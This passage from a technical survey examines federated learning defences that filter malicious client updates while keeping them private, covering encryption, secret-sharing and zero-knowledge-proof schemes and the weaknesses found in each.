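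Attackers can also falsify their own scores. The server can't see whether a client scaled its update to length 1, and the published algorithm includes no check. Suppose three honest clients score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. An attacker takes the last layer of the previous global model, scales it to length 10 and submits it for scoring. Its score is 10, which raises the mean to 3.1, so the honest clients select only the attacker. They could recognize the score as invalid because cosine similarity can't exceed 1, but only after removing the noise. ShieldFL's length check would stop this attack.

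### Lancelot sends the distances to a key centre

Lancelot supports rules based on the distances between clients' models, such as Krum. The server computes the distances under encryption and sends them to the key centre, which holds the secret key. The key centre decrypts and sorts them. It then returns an encrypted list, called a mask, with a 1 for each selected client and a 0 for the others.

If Krum selects the second of three clients, the mask is (0, 1, 0). The server multiplies each client's encrypted model by that client's entry in the mask and adds the products. The sum is an encryption of the second client's model, but the server doesn't learn whose model it is. The server sends the sum to the key centre, which decrypts it and distributes the model to the clients.

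This avoids sorting ciphertexts, so a depth of 3 is enough. Clients have only the public key and never see a score, so an attacker learns less than in DDFed.

The key centre, however, sees the distance between every pair of clients, although Jiang and colleagues claim that the method ensures "zero information leakage". With Krum it also decrypts one client's complete model, and it knows whose model that is because it made the mask. It could decrypt everything else if the server sent it the clients' ciphertexts. Unlike a key centre that only sets up the keys, it has to take part in every round. Users have to trust it not to collude with the server, just as they have to trust the servers in a two-server design not to collude with each other.

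Jiang and colleagues also sped up the calculations, partly through lazy relinearisation, which postpones the step that shrinks a ciphertext after multiplication. A ResNet-50 model with 23.6 million parameters fills 5,758 ciphertexts of 4,096 numbers each. To calculate a squared distance, the server can add up all 5,758 squared ciphertexts and relinearise once instead of 5,758 times. Such changes, together with graphics processors, made Lancelot 16 to 26 times as fast as the same rules in OpenFHE, a widely used encryption library.

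Large groups remain slow because the server has to compare every pair. The following times are for one training epoch of a ResNet-34 model with 21.3 million parameters.

| Rule | Clients | Pairs | Plaintext | OpenFHE | Lancelot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10 | 45 | 30 seconds | 3.2 hours | 9 minutes |
| Multi-Krum | 50 | 1,225 | 41 seconds | 3.9 days | 3.9 hours |
| Median | 100 | 4,950 | 81 seconds | 11 days | 12.4 hours |

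Jiang and colleagues changed the coordinate-wise median to a version that selects clients by distance, which avoids sorting millions of parameters separately.

### Functional encryption reveals only the score

With homomorphic encryption, whoever can decrypt a score can also decrypt an update. Functional encryption separates these abilities. A functional key for a vector y lets the server calculate the inner product of y and an encrypted vector x, but not x itself.

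Suppose one layer of a client's model is (6, 8), and the same layer of the global model is (2, 1). The client adds the random numbers 13 and 5 to its layer and sends the masked values, (19, 13). It also sends a functional key, 13 × 2 + 5 × 1 = 31, which reveals neither 13 nor 5. The server computes 19 × 2 + 13 × 1 = 51 and subtracts the key to get 20, the inner product of (6, 8) and (2, 1).

SRFed puts the values and random numbers into exponents, much as Paillier encryption does. An earlier scheme, NDD-FE, also hid the result in an exponent but needed a slow search to recover it. With Paillier's structure, a result of 7 appears as 1 + 7n, as in the earlier example with n = 35, so the server can read it directly. For one model, this cut the time for the inner products from 56.6 to 9.0 seconds. SRFed also doesn't need NDD-FE's trusted key generator, because the clients create the functional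 keys themselves.

The server divides each inner product by the length of the global model's layer to get one number per layer for each client. It groups clients with similar numbers into clusters and discards the cluster whose members are least similar to its centre. The remaining clients then send a second set of functional keys, which contain pairwise masks that cancel, so the server can decrypt only the sum of their models. Rejected clients must also send their masks, or the masks won't cancel.

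The server therefore sees a few plaintext numbers per client in each round. Lu adds a secret number to every parameter so that the server doesn't get the true results. But the clients use the same number for all parameters and all rounds except the last, so any client can reveal it to the server. The number also has to be small compared with the model's parameters, or it would disturb the clustering.

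Lu assumes a semi-honest server. The server tells the clients which of them it has selected, so a dishonest server could tell one client that it was selected and the others that they were not. Each client's second key covers its own model only if that client believes it was selected. The masks would still cancel, so the combined key would decrypt that one client's complete model, apart from the small secret number. Before sending their keys, clients could compare the lists they received to prevent this.

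The protocol also gives each client a single key for this last step, although the step needs one for each parameter. A single key would work only if the client used the same random number for every parameter, but the server could then divide one ciphertext by another to cancel the random number and reveal the difference between the two parameters. Lu's traffic estimate includes the scoring keys, one per layer, but omits these additional keys.

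Lu's clustering rule also has a gap, because it assumes that malicious models differ from each other more than honest ones do. If all the attackers send the same model, their cluster has no variation, so with two clusters the server would keep the attackers and discard the honest clients. This wouldn't show up in the tests, which covered label flipping and random noise, because both produce varied models.

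### What an inner product misses

An inner product with one known vector doesn't measure changes at right angles to that vector. Suppose a layer of the global model is (3, 4), which has length 5. An honest client sends (4, 3), and SRFed's server calculates 24 / 5 = 4.8. If an attacker sends (403, −296), which is about 100 times as long as the honest update, the server calculates 25 / 5 = 5, which is almost the same result.

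The length would expose the attacker, but this type of functional key can't reveal it, because a squared length is not an inner product with a vector that the server knows. SAMFL, another design that uses functional encryption, instead has clients calculate the lengths of their own updates. Qin, Yang and Tang (2025) point out in *Efficient Byzantine-Robust Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Dimension Compression* that malicious clients can report false lengths.

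The attacker in the example could report a length of 5 instead of about 500. The update's cosine similarity to (3, 4) would then appear to be 25 / (5 × 5) = 1, the maximum. If the server also used the reported length to shorten long updates, it would leave this one at full size. For such a filter to be reliable, the server must either calculate the length itself or receive a proof that the reported length is correct.

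### Encrypting or checking less

FheFL's figures come from encrypting only a small part of each model. One ciphertext holds 8,192 numbers, while the largest model that Rahulamathavan and colleagues list has 9.5 million parameters. They consider encrypting everything impractical, so they encrypt about 8,000 gradients in the layers closest to the input and leave the other 99.9% readable. If their server time of about 30 seconds for ten clients grew in proportion to the number of ciphertexts, the server would need about 9.7 hours per round to process this model fully encrypted.

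Rahulamathavan and colleagues justify the choice with a gradient inversion test on CIFAR-100 images. Encrypting the first hidden layer's gradients spoiled the reconstructions more than encrypting the output layer's did. This is weak evidence of privacy, because an attacker could ignore the encrypted entries and work with the rest. The division that recovered a single neuron's input in the earlier example also works on a later fully connected layer, where it recovers the features the network extracted from the image. The attacker could then search for an image with those features. The researchers also name membership inference, which determines whether a particular record was in the training data, as a threat from readable updates, and encrypting one layer doesn't rule it out.

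DDFed encrypts the whole model but scores only the last layer, so an attacker can send an ordinary last layer and put the harmful changes elsewhere. Scoring every layer closes this gap and adds fairly little time. On CIFAR-10, 60 rounds took about 47 minutes with plain averaging, 51 with only the last layer scored, and 59 with all layers scored.

Qin and colleagues reduce the number of values that the filter has to process under encryption. Theirs is a two-server scheme, but the compression would also help other designs. Clients send masked updates to an aggregation server and share the masks with a checking server, which applies a version of FLTrust. Suppose the update is (3, 4) and the mask is (10, −2), so the aggregation server has (13, 2). The squared length of the update is

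173 + 104 − 2 × 126 = 25

where 173 is the squared length of the masked update, 104 is that of the mask, and 126 is the inner product of the two. Only this last number needs encryption, because neither server has both vectors.

With millions of parameters, even one encrypted inner product per client is slow. The servers therefore multiply both vectors by the same random matrix, which compresses them to k numbers but roughly preserves their lengths. To keep the error in a squared length below a fraction ε with a probability of at least 1 − δ, k must be at least

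(4 + 2 ln(1/δ)) / ε²

For an error of 20% and a probability of 99%, this is about 330 numbers, regardless of the model's size. Qin and colleagues used about 1,100 numbers for a ResNet-18 with 11.2 million parameters. Compression made the calculations 25 to 35 times as fast and cut traffic between the servers by a factor of about 17. It doesn't affect the averaging, because the servers average the complete updates.

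The compression itself gives up little privacy, since neither server sees a compressed update without its mask. The checking server learns each update's length and its similarity to the reference. It also learns the inner product of the update and the mask, which Qin and colleagues don't count. In the example, it can get this number, 22, by subtracting 104 from 126. One such number per round reveals little about an update with millions of parameters.

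The risk to the filter is greater, because the servers choose the random matrix once, before training, and an attacker who knew it could build a long update that compresses to almost nothing. For example, if the matrix added two parameters, the update (50, −50) would have a compressed length of zero. The servers would then underestimate the update's length, just as SAMFL does when a client lies. Qin and colleagues allow for clients that collude with one server, so they can't assume the matrix stays secret. Drawing a new matrix each round, after the clients have sent their updates, would remove this risk, but the checking server could then no longer prepare its encrypted masks before training.

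### What the schemes cost

The results in the table come from each scheme's own paper, except the traffic figures for Lancelot, SRFed and the compression scheme, which are calculated from the published settings.

| Scheme | Clients per round | Model size | Time | Traffic per client and round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FheFL | 10 | 8,192 encrypted parameters | about 30 seconds for aggregation | under 3 MB |
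| DDFed | 10 | 225,000 parameters | about 2 seconds more than plain averaging | no figure |
| Lancelot with Krum | 10 | 23.6 million parameters | about 10 minutes per epoch | at least 1.9 GB |
| SRFed | 20 | small image network, no exact size | 28.7 hours for 100 rounds | about 16 MB |
| Dimension compression | 10 | 11.2 million parameters | 25 to 35 times as fast as without compression | about 90 MB |

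These figures can't be used to rank the schemes because the test setups differed. FheFL was timed on an ordinary PC that processed the clients one after another, while Lancelot ran on high-end graphics processors. Per client and parameter, FheFL took about 0.4 milliseconds and DDFed about 1 microsecond. Part of this gap is due to hardware, but FheFL also multiplies every encrypted update by an encrypted weight, whereas DDFed reveals the selected clients to the server and uses unencrypted weights.

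Qin and colleagues also measured their timings with weak encryption. Their Paillier ciphertexts appear to have 1,024 bits, which implies a 512-bit modulus, and researchers factored a number of that size in 1999. An aggregation server that factored the modulus could decrypt the compressed masks and remove them from the compressed updates. Every encrypted operation in the compression scheme would take much longer with the 6,144-bit ciphertexts that Wu and colleagues assumed for ShieldFL.

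SRFed took 28.7 hours in total, compared with 67.7 hours for ShieldFL on the same equipment. SRFed's total seems to add up the work of all 20 clients. SRFed saves time on the server, but a client needed 28.4 seconds to encrypt one model, compared with 18.9 with ShieldFL and 2.5 with NDD-FE. Lu measured these encryption times on a desktop processor with a small network for handwritten digits, so a phone with a larger model would need far longer in every round.

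## Can servers or clients filter updates that are split into secret shares?

Parties that hold secret shares can add and multiply the hidden values, which lets them compute the distances and similarities that a filter needs. In some designs, the clients hold shares of each other's updates, and a single server learns only the resulting scores. In others, two or more servers hold the shares and run the filter together.

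Client-based designs don't need a second server, but most of them reveal the distance between every pair of updates to the server. Designs with several servers can hide these distances, but they require heavy traffic between the servers and carry the risk that the servers collude.

### Computing a distance from shares

Suppose one client's update is (7, 2) and another's is (5, 5), so their squared distance is 2² + 3² = 13. The clients hide each entry in a straight line, as in the earlier example of Shamir's secret sharing, and give three clients the heights at x = 1, 2 and 3. Each of the three then works through its own column:

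| | Client 1 | Client 2 | Client 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7, hidden in 7 + 3x | 10 | 13 | 16 |
| 5, hidden in 5 + x | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Squared difference | 16 | 36 | 64 |
| 2, hidden in 2 + x | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 5, hidden in 5 + 4x | 9 | 13 | 17 |
| Squared difference | 36 | 81 | 144 |
| Total | 52 | 117 | 208 |

Squaring a hidden number turns the straight line into a parabola. Three points determine a parabola, and its height at x = 0 is 3 × 52 − 3 × 117 + 208 = 13. Each client sends the server only one number per pair of updates, however many parameters the model has.

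*Byzantine-Resilient Secure Federated Learning* (So, Güler and Avestimehr, 2020) builds the BREA protocol on this calculation. Clients round their updates to whole numbers and split them into secret shares among all clients. Each client computes its share of the distance between every pair of updates and sends it to the server, which reconstructs the distances and runs Multi-Krum to select clients. The server announces the selection, each client adds up its shares of the selected clients' updates, and the server reconstructs the sum.

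To protect an update against T colluding clients, the polynomial needs degree T. Squaring doubles the degree, so the server needs 2T + 1 correct results. A client that drops out costs the server one result, and a client that sends a wrong result costs two, because the server has to locate the error as well as make up for it. With A malicious clients and D dropouts, the number of clients N must therefore be at least

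2A + D + 2T + 1

Multi-Krum also requires N to be at least 2A + m + 3, where m is the number of updates it keeps. The tests by So and colleagues used 40 clients with A = 12, T = 7 and m = 13, which allows only one client to drop out.

Error correction repairs corrupted shares but doesn't detect harmful updates. *TIERSECAGG* (Joo, Hong and Shin, 2026) uses it in a system where devices vote on the sign of each gradient entry. The system recovers the correct majority even if some devices send corrupted shares, but it counts a harmful vote like any other if the device shares it correctly.

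### What the server learns from BREA

BREA's clients publish commitments so that others can check their shares, but these commitments reveal the updates because, unlike the Pedersen commitments described earlier, they contain no random factor. For example, with the public number 2 and remainders after division by 23, a client would commit to the value 5 by publishing 9, the remainder of 2⁵. Anyone can recover the 5 by trying 2⁰, 2¹, 2² and so on until the remainder is 9.

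So and colleagues argue that nobody can work out a value from its commitment, but this is true only if there are too many possible values to try. In most of their tests they rounded entries to multiples of 1/1,024, so an entry between −1 and 1 has only 2,049 possible values. Every client receives the commitments and could recover the other clients' complete updates by trying each possible value for each entry. Adding a random factor, as Pedersen commitments do, would prevent this.

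Even with better commitments, the server would learn all the pairwise distances. These distances determine the arrangement of the updates up to rotation, reflection and shift. If three updates are 3, 4 and 5 apart, they form a right-angled triangle, but the server doesn't know where it lies or which way it faces. The sum of the selected updates removes the uncertainty about position, but in a large model many sets of updates still fit both the distances and the sum.

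The server can read individual entries of an honest client's update if it controls two other clients. Suppose the honest client sends (3, 4), and the server's clients send (0, 0) and (1, 0). The squared distances from the honest update are 25 and 20. The server calculates (25 + 1 − 20) / 2 = 3, which is the honest update's first entry. The same two clients reveal the first entry of every other honest update, and each additional client the server controls can reveal one more entry of every honest update.

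So and colleagues assume that the server does not collude with clients. *ByzSecAgg* (Jahani-Nezhad, Maddah-Ali and Caire, 2023) allows the server to collude with up to T clients. However, its privacy guarantee does not cover the information the server needs to select updates, including the distances, so it does not rule out this attack.

### Packing several entries into one share

In BREA, each client sends every other client a share as long as the whole update, so with 100 clients it sends 100 times as much data as the update itself. Packed sharing, also called ramp sharing, hides several entries in one polynomial and so needs fewer shares. But the polynomial must have a higher degree to protect against the same number of colluding clients.

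Packing also complicates the distance calculation, because each polynomial now holds several entries of an update. ByzSecAgg solves this by having each client share its update twice, the second time with the entries in reverse order. For example, if two updates differ by (3, 4), the two versions of the difference are 3 + 4x and 4 + 3x, leaving out the random terms. Their product is 12 + 25x + 12x², and the middle coefficient is the squared distance, 3² + 4² = 25.

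ByzSecAgg requires clients to send much less data than BREA, though the server still learns the distance between every pair of updates. With 100 clients, of which up to ten drop out, ten collude and ten are malicious, ByzSecAgg can divide an update into 25 pieces. According to the formulas of Jahani-Nezhad and colleagues, each client then sends shares 8 times as long as its update, compared with 100 times in BREA. For a million parameters, the commitments of all clients together shrink from a billion numbers to 11,300.

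*RFLPA* (Mai, Yan and Pang, 2024) replaces the pairwise distances with the FLTrust rule, which compares each update with a reference update that the server computes from its own clean data, in this case 200 examples. The clients receive the length of the reference update and shares of its entries. They scale their own updates to the same length, split them into packed secret shares and multiply these by the shares of the reference.

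These products would reveal more than the similarity. Suppose the update is (3, 1, 2, 5), the reference is (1, 2, 2, 0), and each polynomial holds two entries. The server would learn 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7 and 1 × 2 + 5 × 0 = 2 separately, although it needs only the total, 9. If a single polynomial held the whole update, the server could divide each product by the matching reference entry and recover most of the update. To prevent this, RFLPA's clients share their results a second time and add up the parts while they are still hidden, so the server gets one similarity and one length for each client.

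Mai and colleagues compared the resources needed for one round with a model of 1.6 million parameters. They also tested a version of RFLPA that uses Krum, to separate the effect of packing from that of the simpler filter.

| | BREA | RFLPA with Krum | RFLPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic per client, 300 clients | 1.9 GB | 80 MB | 83 MB |
| Traffic per client, 600 clients | 3.8 GB | 90 MB | 83 MB |
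| Computing time per client, 100 clients | 45 minutes | 14 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Computing time per client, 400 clients | 294 minutes | 76 minutes | 43 minutes |
| Server computing time, 400 clients | 287 minutes | 63 minutes | 26 minutes |

Packing accounts for nearly all of the saving in traffic, while both changes save time. RFLPA is also far faster than systems based on homomorphic encryption. With 100 clients, its server needed 7 minutes per round, compared with about 36 hours for ShieldFL. But clients do much of RFLPA's work, and the times come from a 16-core machine. A phone would be slower, and even 43 minutes per round is impractical.

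### Long updates that appear short

An attacker can exploit the wrap-around arithmetic of secret sharing in both BREA and RFLPA. Suppose the modulus is 101. The attacker starts with a harmless update and picks two parameters that no honest client changes, such as those for a word that nobody typed, then adds 10 to one and 1 to the other. This should raise the update's squared distance from every honest update by 10² + 1² = 101, but 101 wraps to 0, so the distance the server computes doesn't change.

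So and colleagues assume that the modulus is large enough to prevent wrapping. This is reasonable for honest updates, but an attacker doesn't have to follow it. With the 32-bit modulus in their experiments, four suitable entries could add a hidden vector of length 64, and larger multiples of the modulus would allow much longer ones. For comparison, their distance calculation is reliable only for updates less than about 45 apart.

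RFLPA's length check has the same gap, because the server receives the squared length only after it has wrapped around. If the reference update is also zero at the chosen parameters, the attacker's similarity score doesn't change either. To close the gap, clients would have to prove that each hidden entry is small.

### When clients' data differ

Distance-based filters work poorly when honest updates lie far apart. *Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Egger and Bitar, 2025) addresses this with nearest-neighbour mixing, which replaces each update with a combination of the updates closest to it.

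Suppose four honest clients send 0.6, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.4, and an attacker sends −20. Averaging each update with its three nearest neighbors changes every honest update to 1.0 and the attacker's to −4.35. Krum can then select a value that represents all four honest clients instead of just one. This also removes the objection that Krum's result exposes a single client's update.

Egger and Bitar's protocol computes distances from Shamir shares, as BREA does, but fixes a leak in the multiplication. In the example with the table of shares, the server reconstructs the entire curve, 13 + 26x + 13x², although it needs only the 13. The other coefficients leak information because they depend on the updates as well as on the random slopes. In Egger and Bitar's protocol, the clients add shares of a random curve that equals zero at x = 0, which hides those coefficients without changing the distance.

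The server then retrieves the mixtures' shares through disguised requests, so that clients can't tell whose updates are neighbours, and reconstructs the distances between the mixtures. It could calculate these distances without the clients, because the pairwise distances between updates, which it already knows, determine the distances between all mixtures of equal size. In the example, an honest client's mixture and the attacker's mixture share three members, and the fourth is 1.4 in one and −20 in the other. The distance between their sums is therefore the distance between those two updates. The server could select a mixture without any further exchange and ask the clients for only that mixture's sum, although they would then learn which updates it contains.

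The traffic per client grows with the number of parameters times the square of the number of clients. Leaving out constants, 40 clients and a million parameters give 1.6 billion numbers. Most of this traffic comes from checking the shares with a method that stays secure however much computing power an attacker has. To reduce the traffic, Egger and Bitar also let clients secret-share a measurement instead of a full gradient. Each client measures how its error changes when the model moves slightly in a random direction, which is the same for all clients. They used this to fine-tune language models.

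### Filtering by a few servers

Servers with additive shares need to exchange messages to multiply. In the earlier example, where sums wrap round at 101, Servers A and B held 45 and 63 as shares of 7, and 90 and 16 as shares of 5. To multiply 7 by 5, they use two random numbers and their product, all prepared in advance and also split into shares. Suppose these are 3, 10 and 30, with the following shares:

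| | Server A | Server B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50 | 54 |
| 10 | 20 | 91 |
| 30 | 77 | 54 |

The servers subtract their shares and publish 7 − 3 = 4 and 5 − 10 = −5. These results reveal nothing, because nobody knows the 3 or the 10. The product of 7 and 5 equals

30 + 4 × 10 − 5 × 3 − 4 × 5 = 35

Each server puts its own shares into this formula, and only Server A subtracts the final 20. Server A gets 77 + 80 − 250 − 20 = −113, which wraps to 89. Server B gets 54 + 364 − 270 = 148, which wraps to 47. 89 and 47 add up to 136, which wraps to 35. Neither server has learned the factors or the product.

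A squared distance takes one such multiplication per parameter, and each multiplication uses up a fresh set of random numbers. This is the main reason private FLAME took about four hours per round in Zhang and colleagues' tests. Their own framework, ABBR, compresses the updates with a random matrix, as Qin and colleagues' scheme does. Each server multiplies its shares by the same public matrix, and the servers don't need to communicate because each one only adds up multiples of its own shares.

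For 32 clients and an error of up to 20% in the squared distances, their formula gives compressed updates of about 650 numbers. Computing the 496 pairwise distances then takes about 320,000 multiplications, compared with 5.6 billion for the full 11.2 million parameters of a ResNet-18. The servers keep the distances in shares and compare them in that form, so they learn which clients the filter accepts but not how far apart the updates are.

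In ABBR, the servers agree on the matrix after the clients have submitted their updates. If the servers choose a new matrix every round, attackers can't tailor an update to it, which they could do in Qin and colleagues' scheme. Compression errors can still let some malicious updates through, so ABBR also shortens long updates that pass.

Other systems simplify the filter. FLOD (2021) reduces each entry of an update to its sign. Its two servers count how often the signs differ from those of a trusted reference update, which avoids most of the multiplication. ELSA (2023) also splits the server's role between two organisations. According to Mai and colleagues, it only limits the length of updates, and adapting it to rules such as Krum would be "completely impractical". SAFEFL (2023) is a software framework for testing filters under different secure-computation protocols.

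### More than two servers

*MUDGUARD* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses more than two servers and allows fewer than half of them to be malicious. Unlike the semi-honest servers in ABBR, the malicious servers may falsify results as well as try to read updates. Clients check the totals they receive with a hash function that works on sums.

MUDGUARD also allows most clients to be malicious, without needing clean data on the server. For each client, the servers calculate a list of its similarities to all the others, and group clients with similar lists. They average each group separately and return the result only to its members, so they don't have to decide which group is honest. Attackers who form their own group therefore damage only their own model.

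This helps honest clients, but an operator who wants a single model still has to decide which group to trust. Honest clients with unusual data may also end up in a group of their own and lose the benefit of everyone else's data. Small groups also create a privacy risk. If an honest client lands in a group of attackers, the attackers can subtract their own updates from the group's total and recover the honest client's update. MUDGUARD adds random noise to each group's result to limit this leak.

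In a test with ResNet-18, a round took 48 seconds and used 5.9 GB of traffic, compared with 24 seconds and 0.76 GB for ordinary federated learning. Before optimisation, a round took 95 seconds and used 16.3 GB, so optimisation saved 49% of the time and 64% of the traffic. Wang and colleagues claim larger savings of 66% to 69% in time and 67% to 89% in traffic.

### Finding medians among a million clients

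*GISKARD* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) replaces the central server with a tree of small committees of clients. Sorting makes private medians computationally demanding, so the committees instead search for each median with yes-or-no questions.

Suppose four honest clients have the values 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.0, an attacker has −20, and the search for the median runs from −2 to 2. The clients are first asked whether their value is at most 0. Only the attacker answers yes, so the median must be higher. When they are asked about 1, three honest clients and the attacker answer yes, so the median is at most 1. Questions about 0.5 and 0.75 each get one yes, so the median is between 0.75 and 1. The clients secret-share their answers, and the committees check that each answer is 0 or 1 before adding them up. An attacker can therefore change each count by at most one, whatever value it claims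 to have.

For values between −1 and 1 and a precision of 0.001, the search takes 11 questions per parameter. Each question after the first depends on the previous answer, so the clients can't answer them all at once. Touat and colleagues tested networks of up to a million clients and report that the busiest client's traffic was almost a thousand times lower than in the closest competing system.

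The committees reveal each count with added noise, which provides differential privacy. The noise must grow with the number of parameters it protects. With the privacy parameter ρ at 0.5, answering 11 questions about a single parameter requires noise with a standard deviation of about 3 clients. Protecting a million parameters together at the same level would require a standard deviation of about 3,300 clients. Noise of that size would have little effect on counts taken over a million clients, but it would make counts over a thousand clients useless.

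Giskard tolerates malicious clients if they make up less than a quarter of the network, but its committees have to be fairly large. If 20% of all clients are malicious, a random committee of 20 has about a 9% chance of being at least one-third malicious, which is more than the underlying protocol can tolerate. A committee needs about 240 members to reduce that chance to one in a million. Touat and colleagues also assume that the attacker chooses which clients to corrupt before the protocol starts. The committees stay the same after set-up, so an attacker who could corrupt clients later might target all the members of one committee.

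### Which parties have to be honest?

The schemes make very different assumptions, and the ones that reveal least depend on several servers or on large committees.

| Scheme | Who works on the shares | What it reveals besides the result | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| BREA | All clients | All pairwise distances, and the updates through the commitments | The server and clients don't collude |
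| ByzSecAgg | All clients | All pairwise distances | At most T clients collude |
| Egger and Bitar's protocol | All clients | All pairwise distances | The server and clients don't collude |
| RFLPA | All clients | One similarity and one length per client | The server has clean data |
| ABBR | Two servers | Which clients passed | The servers are semi-honest and don't collude |
| MUDGUARD | More than two servers | A noisy average for each group | Fewer than half of the servers are malicious |
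| Giskard | Committees of clients | Noisy counts | Less than a quarter of clients are malicious |

RFLPA tolerates fewer malicious clients than its tests suggest. Mai and colleagues tested it with up to 30% attackers, but these followed the protocol apart from sending harmful updates. With 100 clients and the published settings, the polynomials have degree 40 and their products have degree 80. The calculation therefore needs 81 correct results and can correct at most nine wrong ones, even if no client drops out. Ten or more attackers could block every round by sending false results.

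A dishonest server is a greater danger to privacy. Mai and colleagues claim security against a server that actively interferes, and RFLPA's clients sign their messages so that the server can't alter them. But the server tells the clients how much weight to give each update, and it could announce a weight of 1 for one client and 0 for all the others. The sum it reconstructs would then be that client's complete update. The published algorithm has no step in which clients check the weights.

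So and colleagues suggest that BREA's clients refuse to answer if the server selects too few of them. This stops the simplest version of the attack, but a server could still send different lists to different clients. In their test setting, eight correct shares are enough to reconstruct a sum. The server could send half of the clients a list of 13 selected clients, and send the other half the same list with one client left out. Subtracting one sum from the other would give the missing client's update. Clients could compare their lists before answering, as in SRFed, but this would add another exchange of messages to every round.

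## Can a client prove that a hidden update is within bounds?

A client can hide its update and attach a zero-knowledge proof that the update meets a condition, usually a limit on its length. The server checks each proof, rejects clients whose proofs fail and adds up the other updates without reading them. It doesn't need to compare updates with each other.

These proofs prevent a single client from dominating the average with an enormous update, and most designs need only one server. But a small update can still be harmful, and the proofs require a lot of computation and data transfer. In *RoFL*, Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021) measured 157 seconds of proving time for a model with 262,000 parameters, and the client had to send 72 times as much data as without encryption.

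### How far a length limit restricts an attacker

Suppose each of n clients may send an update of length B at most, and k of the clients are malicious. A sum of vectors is never longer than the sum of their lengths, so the malicious clients' part of the average has a length of at most

k · B / n

If the server averages updates from 100 clients and limits the size of each update to 1, ten malicious clients can shift the average by up to 0.1 per round. If they take part in 50 rounds and always push in the same direction, they can contribute a total shift of up to 5.

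The effect of the attackers' 0.1 depends on how closely the honest updates agree. If all 90 honest clients send the same update of length 1, their part of the average has a length of 0.9, nine times the attackers' part. If their updates are all at right angles to each other, their part has a length of √90 / 100, or about 0.095, slightly less than the attackers' 0.1. Real updates usually fall between these extremes, and non-IID data can bring them closer to the right-angled case.

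The formula also assumes that all clients have equal weight. If the server weights updates by dataset size, the limit has to apply to the weighted update, because clients report their own dataset sizes.

Like norm clipping, the plaintext version of this rule, the proofs need a well-chosen limit. A tight limit slows training because honest clients must shorten their updates, while a loose one lets attackers scale theirs up. Honest updates also shrink as the model improves, so a fixed limit becomes looser over time. Lycklama and colleagues suggest that clients report the lengths of their updates and that the server set the limit at 1.5 times the median. Clients can lie about their lengths, but this has little effect on the median. If ten of 100 clients report huge lengths, the median rises only to about the 56th percentile of the honest clients' lengths. The server learns the reported lengths,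 which Lycklama and colleagues consider a marginal loss of privacy.

They also tested how well limits work against backdoors in models for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 images. Without a limit, an attacker with one client could plant a backdoor in a single round by scaling its update by a factor of 30 or 100. Limits of 4 and 5 prevented this, even when the attacker adapted to them.

### One round of RoFL

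RoFL builds on a later version of Bonawitz and colleagues' masking protocol. Each client puts its value and mask into exponents instead of adding them together. The earlier commitment example used the public numbers 2 and 3 and kept only remainders after division by 23. With the same numbers, a client with value w and mask r sends 2ʷ · 3ʳ, which is a Pedersen commitment, and 2ʳ, which lets the server check the mask. Together they form an ElGamal commitment.

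| | Value | Mask | 2ʷ · 3ʳ | 2ʳ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 16 |
| Client 2 | 1 | 9 | 13 | 6 |
| Client 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 8 |
| Product | | | 4 | 9 |

A round then has five steps:

1. **Commit.** Each client sends such a pair for every parameter and proves that both numbers in a pair contain the same mask.
2. **Prove the range.** Each client proves that every value lies in the permitted range, for example from 0 to 3.
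3. **Prove the length.** Each client also commits to the square of every value. Multiplying these commitments gives a commitment to the squared length, and the client proves that this is below B².
4. **Check.** The server verifies the proofs and discards clients whose proofs fail.
5. **Aggregate.** The server multiplies the remaining clients' commitments and removes the masks.

In the example, the server learns from the masking protocol that the masks add up to 16, which becomes 5 because exponents wrap round at 11 here. The server confirms that 2⁵ leaves 9, the product in the last column. It then divides the other product, 4, by 3⁵ and gets 18, which is 2⁶, so the values add up to 6. Finding an exponent is impractical for large random numbers, but a sum of small values leaves few possibilities to check. For 262,000 parameters, the search took 0.39 seconds.

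The client must also prove in step 3 that it squared its values correctly. Client 3 holds the value 3 and has sent the commitment 9. To commit to the square, which is also 9, it picks a new random number, 7, and computes 2⁹ · 3⁷, which leaves 12. It can also get 12 by cubing its first commitment and multiplying by 3⁹, since 9³ · 3⁹ leaves 12. The client proves that it knows both exponents, 3 and 9, and that the first is the value in its original commitment. A client that had committed to a number smaller than the true square could not prove this.

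RoFL builds its range proofs with Bulletproofs, a proof system that merges the proofs for all parameters into one. A merged proof for 262,144 eight-bit values is about 1.5 KB, according to the Bulletproofs size formula. RoFL's heavy traffic comes instead from the commitments and from the proofs that both numbers in each pair contain the same mask.

### Why every entry needs its own limit

A limit on the sum of squares is not enough, because the sum can wrap around the modulus, as it can in BREA and RFLPA. For example, with a modulus of 101 and a limit of 25 on the sum, an update of (10, 1) would pass, because 10² + 1² = 101, which wraps to 0.

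RoFL therefore also limits each entry to B. This doesn't exclude any honest client's update, since one entry larger than B would already make the whole update too long. The 10 now fails the range proof. With d parameters, the sum of squares can't exceed d · B², so it never wraps around if the modulus is larger than that. For a million parameters stored as eight-bit numbers, the sum is at most about 65 billion, while RoFL's modulus has 76 digits.

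Negative numbers need some care because −3 wraps to 98 when the modulus is 101. To prove that a value lies between −5 and 5, a client can add 5 to it and prove that the result lies between 0 and 10.

If the server limits only the individual entries of an update and not its length, it can save work with spot checks. The clients first send all their commitments, and the server then picks which entries they must prove are within the limit. Lycklama and colleagues assume that a harmful update breaks the limit in at least 0.5% of its entries. About 3,700 random checks would then miss every violation less than once in 100 million times, however large the model is. An update that breaks the limit in only one of 262,000 entries would pass the same checks almost 99% of the time, but its damage would have to come from that one entry. Spot checks don't work with a length limit, because a single unchecked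 entry can make the sum of squares wrap around and hide an update of any length.

### Masks, shares and ciphertexts that corrupt the sum

A client can also choose a permitted value but tamper with its encryption. In the earlier masking example, client 3 held the value 2 and subtracted the masks 910 and 150. If it subtracts 160 instead of 150, the total falls from 13 to 3, even though a range proof for the value 2 would still be correct.

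RoFL detects this when the server compares the sum of the masks with the product of the 2ʳ numbers. Clients don't have to prove that they generated each mask correctly, which Lycklama and colleagues consider too resource-intensive. But the comparison covers only the total, so it doesn't show which client caused a mismatch. The server has to abandon the round and try again with other clients, and an attacker can exploit this to delay training.

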